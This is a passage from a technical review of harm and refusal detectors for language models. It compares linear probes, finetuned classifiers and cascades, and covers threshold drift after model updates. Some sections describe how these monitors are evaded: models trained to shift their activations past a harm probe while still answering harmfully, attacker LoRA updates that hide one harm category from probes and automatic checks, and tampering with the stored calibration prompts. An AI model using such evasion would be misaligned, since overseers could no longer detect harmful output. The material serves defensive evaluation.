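Le and colleagues also measured how far training moved the features. Ordinary training moved them most in the middle and final layers, and anchoring generally reduced the movement. But the strongest anchoring, which kept the features closest to the original, gave lower accuracy than light anchoring. On a Qwen model, even light anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, from 59.4% to 56.8%.

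Le and colleagues trained linear probes only on the features of models they had already finetuned, so there is no frozen-feature baseline. The probes were more accurate with the anchored model than with the ordinary one, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 4.1 points on HelpSteer3. Distortion alone doesn't predict the gain on HelpSteer3, because finetuning should improve features on its own training data. Anchoring may also have kept the student from copying its teacher's mistakes.

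Anchoring's average effect was also small. Across all the OOD tests, ordinary students scored 6.37 points below a large model trained on true labels from the test dataset. Anchoring cut that gap to 5.45 points. Replacing the weak labels with true ones, still from a different dataset than the test, left a gap of 5.22 points. Some of that remaining gap could also come from finetuning distorting the features, since the models trained on true labels were finetuned too. But the datasets also differ in their annotators, what counts as a better answer, and length. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues don't claim that changes in the features are the only cause.

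A simpler explanation is that both methods learn surface cues, and the linear model of Kumar and colleagues shows why freezing might not prevent this. Suppose every good training answer is short and every bad one is long. Write a good answer as $(1, 1)$, for quality and brevity, and a bad one as $(-1, -1)$. The pretrained backbone multiplies quality by $a$ and brevity by $b$. A probe trained from zero gives the two features weights proportional to $a$ and $b$, so its score for a good but long answer, $(1, -1)$, is proportional to

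$$a\cdot a + b\cdot(-b) = a^2 - b^2.$$

If the backbone represents brevity more strongly than quality, both the probe and a model finetuned from a zero head get this answer wrong. The new input is at right angles to all the training inputs, so finetuning leaves its features at $(a, -b)$, and the head keeps pointing along $(a, b)$. Distortion makes the score smaller without changing its sign. In this example the probe and the finetuned model make exactly the same mistakes, but real networks can behave differently, as LoRA's much worse result on short and long answers shows.

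The experiments mostly fit this account. In GENIES, most methods' scores rise and fall together across shifts, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that the methods rely on similar features. Surface cues probably explain most of the failures on new kinds of lies and preferences, and distortion may add to these failures when the head is new and there are few labels.

Maiya and colleagues have the most direct evidence that probes learn such cues. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B with each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. They also fitted probes without labels, by finding the direction along which the activation differences varied most. The unlabelled probes did better in 22 of the 30 transfers and tied in three. For example, a probe trained on labels about the order and causes of events scored an F1 of 0.58 on judging summaries, while its unlabelled counterpart scored 0.76.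 Training on labels had made the probe rely on features specific to its own dataset. Feature distortion can't explain the worse transfer, since the backbone was frozen.

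## When do probes on frozen features fail?

A probe can score almost perfectly on its own test set and still fail in use. It may have learned to detect style instead of harm from its training data, a long prompt may dilute the signal it reads, its threshold may not suit new data, or an update may have changed the model it reads. Finetuned classifiers can also learn style, miss attacks in long prompts and need new thresholds, but model updates are a special problem for probes because a probe usually reads the activations of the model it protects.

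### Learning style instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that harm probes mostly learn how harmful prompts are phrased. They trained probes on seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the final layer's activation at the last token. Each training set contained at most 500 prompts from each of two collections, one harmful and one harmless. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

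The probes were then tested on other collections of prompts. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The last three columns show the share of prompts flagged as harmful.

| Backbone | Harmful training set | ID accuracy | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
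| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These results use a fixed threshold, and Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so some of the collapse could come from a badly placed threshold. But that can't fully explain the last row, where the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts over ten times as often as harmful AdvBench ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless. The larger backbone didn't help.

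To test the idea directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content but keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A harm detector should not flag these cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes wrongly flagged.

| Backbone | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
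|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Across all the training sets and models tested, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. The paraphrased prompts are the best evidence that phrasing was responsible, since their content is just as harmless as the cleaned prompts' content. Individual words also mattered, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming.

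Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These were 84% to 100% accurate on in-distribution tests, usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score well on such tests without representing harm at all, though this doesn't show that the probes did so. A probe on the first layer, where the backbone has done almost no processing, reached 94% to 98%, which points to the same weakness in the tests.

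The backbones had better information than the probes used. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the backbones whether each prompt was safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes didn't extract that information because their training didn't require it. As with the short and long answers in GENIES, a surface cue can fit the labels as well as the intended judgement does.

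Finetuning on the same labels has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues didn't finetune any classifiers, so their results give reason to be careful with training data and tests but don't show that finetuning would have done better. The small models that Alderete and colleagues finetuned also raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose harmless prompts share the style and vocabulary of its harmful ones, but this only partly solved the problem. At the default threshold, a 0.5 estimated probability of harm, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on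 OR-Bench. XSTest has only 450 prompts, built from 18 patterns, so a probe can learn to handle those patterns and still flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous in other ways.

More data and a more flexible classifier don't necessarily close the gap. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts. On Gemma-3-27B, a linear probe scored an F1 of 97.8 on a held-out part of the training set and 88.0 on the official test set. A polynomial classifier that could combine activations nonlinearly scored 98.3 and 88.9. (F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, so a different mix in the test set may explain some of the drop.)

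### Labels for conversations, scores for tokens

Weak supervision is another reason why probes that monitor a conversation as it unfolds may rely on individual words. These probes have to score every token, but each training label covers a whole conversation and doesn't identify which tokens made it harmful.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* traces many false alarms to the way earlier probes were trained, which gave most of the weight to the highest-scoring tokens or short windows. If the name of a pathogen appears often in harmful conversations, a probe can fit many of the labels by giving that name a high score. It then flags biologists who use the name. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data, as Anthropic had done, reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, so the paper uses a different training objective.

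The probe averages the scores of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows rather than using only the top one. For harmless conversations only, the loss also penalizes variance in the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well usually made the probe worse, probably because real attacks can have suspicious passages in several separate places.

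Averaging eight windows gives limited protection against a single extreme token score because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to up to 16 consecutive windows, so one extreme score can raise all eight windows in the average. The variance penalty should help, because in a harmless conversation such a score stands out from the others.

On the biological tests, the new probe caught about 36% more attacks at a 1% false positive rate than earlier streaming probes. On the chemical tests, the two changes together raised log-space AUROC by 1.7 to 2.8 points, mostly by averaging several windows. On Llama, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. The probe still did poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where the suspicious words aren't isolated.

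### Attacks hidden in long prompts

A probe that works on short prompts can fail completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones included a request for help with a cyberattack at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

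Averaging over all tokens gives a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt only about 0.01% of the weight. Attention pooling ought to solve this problem, because it learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. But the weights have to add up to one. If each of an attack's $m$ tokens gets $e^g$ times the weight of a harmless token, the attack's total share of a prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{m e^g}{m e^g + (T-m)}.$$

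With $g = 5$ and $m = 100$, the share is 94% in a 1,000-token prompt and 1.6% in a 900,000-token one. A gap of 5 is already enough for short prompts, so training on them does not push the probe toward a larger $g$.

Taking the maximum over tokens removes the dilution, because harmless text can't lower the highest score. It can, however, produce a higher one by accident. If a harmless token crosses the threshold with probability $q$, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm with probability

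$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

For $q$ of one in a million, that is 0.1% at 1,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network first processes each activation, and the probe then computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. The prompt's score is the highest $\bar v_t$. Each average covers only ten tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack, and a single odd token is usually averaged with ordinary ones.

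| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum over single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, maximum over windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |
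| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The fifth row shows that an ordinary attention probe handles long prompts well if its training data include them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. A better pooling rule gave similar results without the extra cost.

The selected probe still flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, while the attention probe trained on short ones flagged none. It also had weaknesses unrelated to length. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. For attacks that developed over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

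Kramár and colleagues compared their probes only with prompted models, so their study doesn't show whether a finetuned classifier would handle long prompts better. Flash-Lite's result shows that a model that reads the text can also fail on long prompts. A small finetuned classifier might have to read a long prompt in pieces and keep the highest score, and more pieces would then mean a higher chance of a false alarm.

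### Thresholds set on other data

A threshold carries over to new data only if the scores have the same distribution. Prompts from a different source can shift all the scores together, for instance by being longer or more formal. If every score falls by 3, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold that used to catch most attacks may now catch almost none.

In an extreme case from the Gemini study, one of the maximum-based probes, with a threshold set on short prompts, flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

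Tsatsos measured the effect between two collections of short prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The ranking of prompts also got worse, but less sharply.

Overfitting is probably part of why the threshold failed. The probes used on OR-Bench were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights can give its training prompts far more extreme scores than new ones. A threshold set on those scores is then too high for any new data, even from the same source. That would explain why the default threshold of one half, which doesn't depend on the training scores, caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts.

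The remedy is to set the threshold on held-out prompts from the traffic that the detector will see. Setting it for a target false positive rate requires only harmless prompts, which make up most ordinary traffic, but the sample must be large. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold, and the actual false positive rate typically varies by about a third from one sample to the next. With 5,000 prompts, it varies by about a seventh.

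A new threshold can't repair a poor ranking. Suppose harmful and harmless scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$. An AUROC of $A$ then means that their averages are

$$\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\,\sigma$$

apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the weakest of Tsatsos's probes on OR-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.669, the gap is about $0.62\sigma$. At a 1% false positive rate, such a probe would catch only about 4% of toxic prompts, however carefully the operator chose the threshold.

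### Updates to the model underneath

When a developer replaces a model with a newer version, the probe's weights stay the same but the activations change. Tsatsos tested how much this affects the probe's ranking of prompts. One set of updates was DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which are base models further trained on text from a stronger DeepSeek model. Distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 30° to 35°, yet the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

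If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, and each class were spread equally in all directions, an old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes. For these models that is 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that don't affect the probe's score, so the size of the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so distillation doesn't seem to have disturbed harm features in particular.

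The false alarm rate was less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, the old probes flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the distilled models, compared with 29–42% in the base models.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports 18 tests of probes across 16 public model updates. In each test, the researchers trained a probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

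| Update | False positive rate, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
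| OLMo-2-7B, supervised finetuning to preference training | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratios are averages over many random splits of the data, so the ratio in this row differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) In the fourth row, the detector became too lenient and caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. An operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed both changes.

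The cause is mostly a change in the average and the spread of the scores. If the harmless scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the simplest prediction for a prompt with old score $s$ is

$$s' = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

In the second half of the study, this formula predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases. A version that allowed only the average to change was that accurate in 73% of cases. Even a modest shift in scores can greatly increase false positives, because a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate lies far out in the tail. If scores are normally distributed, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and about 15% of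 harmless prompts exceed it.

Updates to base models did more damage than updates to instruction-tuned models. In the first half of the study, where every update started from a base model, the false positive rate crossed the twofold limits in eight of nine tests. In the second half, where nearly all updates started from an instruction-tuned model, it crossed them in three of nine. The two halves also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the difference.

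The content of the training data also matters. When the researchers finetuned Mistral-7B themselves, safety data moved the false positive rate over five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as ordinary instructions did. This is a concern because a developer would least expect the safety monitor to go wrong after a safety update, though the researchers made only one training run with each dataset.

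*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in six models finetuned on harmful examples. Probes from before the finetuning kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, but their thresholds gave at most 60% accuracy in 49 of 72 tests.

Finetuning the backbone can improve a probe that was trained beforehand. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, probes had an AUROC of about 0.6 on attacks written in character-level ciphers, because the backbone couldn't read them. After the researchers finetuned the backbone to read them, the same probe reached up to 0.989. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the old threshold may still have needed adjusting.

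A shifted threshold is easy to fix without new labels. The operator runs about 1,000 saved harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first half of the study, this brought the average false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. It can't guarantee the old detection rate, however. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe with the reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%.

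The stored prompts have to be protected from tampering. With a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, at most ten may reach the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that the probe scores very highly, those alone reach the limit of ten, so the new threshold ends up above the score of every remaining harmless prompt. After such an attack, the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

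A separate finetuned classifier avoids the problem because it processes the text with its own weights. A prompt gets the same score before and after the chatbot's update, so the threshold for prompts still works. If the classifier also scores responses, it may need a new threshold for those, since the updated chatbot may write differently.

The protection comes from using a separate model, not from finetuning. A probe on a separate backbone that nobody updates is just as stable, but it requires running that backbone on every prompt. Conversely, a classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the deployed model still depends on the layers below, so updating those layers can shift its scores.

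### Training a model against its own probe

A developer might update a model specifically to change a probe's scores, using a harm probe as a training signal and rewarding the model for activations that the probe classifies as harmless. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) tests this on chat models that had lost the ability to refuse or never had it. A penalty on changes in the output distribution kept the models close to their original behavior.

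When the probe stayed fixed during training, the models remained useful but their responses stayed largely harmful. The models had learned to shift their activations across the probe's boundary, though a different linear probe could still detect harmful content from those activations.

The geometry makes this an easy solution. A linear probe's score changes at the same rate along $w$ for every input, so one shift works for all of them:

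$$w\cdot\left(h - c\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}\right) + b = (w\cdot h + b) - c.$$

Every score falls by $c$, whatever the text contains. The model can score below the probe's threshold without changing what it writes, as long as the shift doesn't disrupt the later layers. The ranking of the scores doesn't change, so a new threshold or a refitted probe would detect the harm again.

Refitting the probe during training, either by continuing to train it as the model changed or by retraining it from scratch at every step, prevented this evasion. In both cases, the models complied with far fewer harmful requests and became modestly less useful. They usually interpreted harmful prompts in a harmless way or changed the subject, and rarely refused outright. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, so this kind of training needn't stop later monitors from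 reading a model's activations.

An attacker who controls an update can use the same method more selectively. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, the researchers trained small LoRA updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm and leave everything else unchanged. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points, even after the operator reset the threshold. Those three attempts triggered neither of two automatic checks, one for a fall in overall AUROC and the other for a change in the scores of harmless prompts. Rerunning a few dozen stored harmful prompts from each category exposed all three, but the researchers designed that check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

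## How should a harm or refusal detector be built and tested?

In published comparisons, the backbone, the labels or the tuning usually differs along with the method, so a team can't tell from them which detector will work best on its own data. A team can find out by training several classifiers on one backbone with one set of labels, then testing them on kinds of prompts that none of them was trained on. It also has to work out how many alarms each detector would raise in real traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

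### Five classifiers on one backbone

| Classifier | What the team trains | What the team tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The head | Penalty on large weights |
| LP-FT | The head, then all weights | Penalty, then learning rate and stopping point |
| LoRA | A new head and small added matrices | Learning rate, rank, stopping point |
| Full finetuning | A new head and all weights | Learning rate, stopping point |
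| Prompted model | Nothing | Wording of the question |

The first four should share a readout, such as a linear head on the last token of a question appended to the prompt, because a difference in pooling alone can determine which method scores best. The gap between the probe and LP-FT then measures the effect of changing the weights, and the gap between LP-FT and full finetuning measures the effect of the starting head. The team can test its best probe separately, with a middle layer and better pooling, since it would deploy that one.

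The wording of the appended question also affects the probe's performance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested different instructions placed after the user's text. Asking the model to classify the input raised AUROC on unfamiliar attack types by up to about four points, even when the class labels were meaningless. Off-topic instructions, and instructions that only asked the model to pay attention, helped little. The benefit varied with the model and the readout, so the wording is another setting to choose on validation data.

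Wording can matter even more for a prompted model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a prompt for detecting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Detection ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Some of this variation may only reflect how readily each wording leads the model to answer yes, which a threshold could correct if the model gave a score. McKenzie and colleagues obtained a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, one calling the prompt high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. This also avoided refusals, which were common on their test prompts. However, Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their cyberattack prompt and found no significant improvement.

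Each trained classifier should get the same number of tuning runs, with learning rates spanning at least two orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues found that a small batch size made their partly retrained models less sensitive to the learning rate, so a poorly chosen rate is less likely to make the comparison unfair.

Repeated runs are necessary because small leads are often chance. Suppose the AUROC of each method varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

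$$0.02\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.013,$$

so a lead of less than about 0.025 means little. Each run should also draw a different training sample, since a new seed alone doesn't change a linear probe. The test set adds its own uncertainty. With 200 harmful prompts, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Picking the best of many runs would favor the probe, because retraining it takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered test error by a median of 0.003 across designs compared with a typical seed, while replacing the simplest design with the best one lowered it by 0.039. A team should therefore report averages over seeds and put any spare effort into the probe's design.

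### Holding out whole groups of prompts

A random split puts near-copies of the same request into training and test data, so it measures only ID performance. To measure OOD performance, the team has to hold out entire groups, such as categories of harm. With ten categories, it could train on seven, choose settings on one and test on the other two, then rotate until every category has been in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with whole datasets, leaving one out of training each time.

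The same applies to languages and to formats such as direct questions, role-play, code and long conversations. It's best to hold out one kind of group at a time. If the test prompts covered an unfamiliar harm in an unfamiliar language, either change could have caused a drop in performance.

Kramár and colleagues also made their validation data differ from their test data. They took ordinary harmless prompts from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The validation prompts excluded coding, and the test prompts were all about coding. No prompt appeared in more than one split. If validation and test data come from the same source, tuning can adapt the detector to that source, and the test results can then overstate how well it will perform in deployment.

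The harmless test prompts should include many that sound harmful. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts collected questions such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Other examples were synthetic conversations that seem to build up to an attack but never reach one. McKenzie and colleagues added about 100 handwritten cases. In one, a person had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked if that was wrong. Their probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Conversely, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

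A team should report false alarms on ordinary prompts separately from those on alarming but harmless prompts, because ordinary prompts are far more common. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on alarming but harmless prompts a weight of 2. These weights can change which detector ranks first. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted test error than an attention probe (2.04% against 2.50%), but the probe has the lower plain average of the nine published error rates (9.4% against 10.3%). A team should therefore fix its weights before it looks at any results.

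Developers should also choose every threshold on data separate from the test set and compare methods at the same false positive rate, because a poor detector can look excellent if either its detection rate or its false positive rate is left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a ready-made prompt-injection detector, finetuned from a small text model, that flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the harmful requests and 8% of the hidden instructions. Another detector built on the same model caught 99.8% but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

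Averages over categories can mislead in a similar way, because the better detector depends on which attacks the operator expects. In the same paper, a probe caught 64.7% of plain harmful requests, while a ready-made guard caught 97.4%. But the probe's detection rate was 31 points higher on jailbreaks and 26 points higher on hidden instructions. Their false positive rates were similar, at 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for the guard.

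### What different results suggest

The team should repeat the comparison with smaller training sets, such as 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 labels, because the trend helps identify the cause of a gap.

| Result | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe loses on ID and OOD data, and more labels don't help | Weak features or too simple a readout | Try other layers and a more flexible readout on the frozen features |
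| Full finetuning wins on ID data but loses to both the probe and LP-FT on OOD data | Feature distortion | Fit a new head to the finetuned features |
| Finetuning varies greatly between seeds and improves quickly with more labels | Too few labels | Label more prompts, especially of new kinds |
| All trained classifiers fail on the same held-out groups, but the prompted model does well | Surface cues in the training data | Edit prompts to remove the harm and keep the style |
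| Every method fails on one group, including the prompted model | Unclear labels, or knowledge the backbone lacks | Have people relabel a sample |
| AUROC holds up but the error rates change | A misplaced threshold | Reset the threshold on new harmless prompts |

The prompted model is a useful comparison even if nobody plans to deploy it, because it wasn't trained on the labels and so can't have picked up their quirks. If it correctly classifies examples that every trained classifier gets wrong, the backbone contains the necessary information and the training data probably caused the errors.

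To check whether finetuning distorted the features, the team can fit two new heads on a few hundred labeled prompts from the held-out groups, one using the frozen features and the other using the finetuned features. If both heads do well, the finetuned features still contain the needed information, but the original head no longer fits those features. If only the head on the frozen features does well, finetuning has made the information harder to extract.

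A probe can rely on a very small surface cue. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being monitored. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50. Removing a random passage of the same length made almost no difference, which rules out that any edit would have broken the probe. Another control, which takes little compute, is a classifier that only counts words. If it scores nearly as well as the five main classifiers, the test is too easy to distinguish between the five.

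### From error rates to alarms

The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. A harm detector that did as well on 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, would catch 43 harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 234 would be real, so an operator couldn't reasonably block every flagged request.

A second classifier that checks only the flagged requests changes this. The calculation assumes it catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The first row of the table uses the probe's measured rates. The other rows use detection rates of 69% and 81%, calculated by assuming that scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves with the same spread.

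| First-stage false positive rate | Harmless requests passed on | Harmful requests passed on | Final false alarms | Final catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 43 | 100 | 39 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 69 | 500 | 62 |
| 10% | 99,990 | 81 | 1,000 | 73 |

With the strictest first stage, more than a quarter of the final alarms are real. But the second stage never receives the 57 harmful requests that the first stage missed, so catching any of them would require the first stage to pass on more requests. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could work as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are far too high for a detector that blocks requests by itself.

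The 1% figure for the second stage is optimistic because the harmless requests that reach it are ones the first classifier scored as suspicious, so they are harder than average. If the second stage flagged 5% of them, the first row would have 500 false alarms. The team should measure the second classifier on requests that the first one passes to it.

### What the two stages cost

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of running each stage on a request, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. Since harmful requests are so rare, the average cost is

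$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

A probe makes $c_1$ tiny. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost of a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers and 4,096 activation coordinates per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each coordinate, so it uses

$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A language model needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. That is about 21,000 times as many.

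This only works if the 27-billion-parameter model is already running to answer the user. A team that had to run it just for the probe would need about 54 billion operations per token, almost seven times as many as the separate small model needs. That team would do better to finetune the small model or put the probe on a backbone of the same size.

If the large model is running anyway, checking every request with the 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15% to the cost. With a probe in front that passes on 5.5% of requests, the average falls to

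$$0.0004 + 0.055 \times 8 \approx 0.44$$

billion operations per token, or 0.8% of the large model's own cost. Nearly all of that is the second stage, so halving the share of requests passed on would halve the total.

Appending a 30-token question to a 1,000-token prompt adds about 3% to the computation, the same figure that Cunningham and colleagues used for their suffix probe in 2025. David and Fomin avoided processing the prompt twice by copying its stored intermediate results and running the instruction on the copy, so the instruction didn't affect the answer the user received.

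Delay matters as well as computation. A probe can score each token as the model writes it, while a separate classifier needs its own pass over the text. In a cascade, only the requests passed on to the classifier have to wait for that extra pass.

### Cascades that developers have built

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers for the first stage of a cascade, with their largest finetuned model as the second stage. A moving-average probe and a model with one retrained layer did best. Either could reduce total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The probe was the better choice when total compute had to stay below 5% of the largest model's.

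Their production system came later. In it, a linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where each $z$ is a classifier's output before its conversion to a probability. The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million requests, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 flags. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would still be false.

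The paper compares four systems. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by human testers | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One finetuned classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
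| Small finetuned classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and finetuned classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost formula explains the eightfold saving in the last row. In the earlier cascade, the first classifier cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the cost of running the second on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. (A cost of about 1% of the main model's computation, the figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.)

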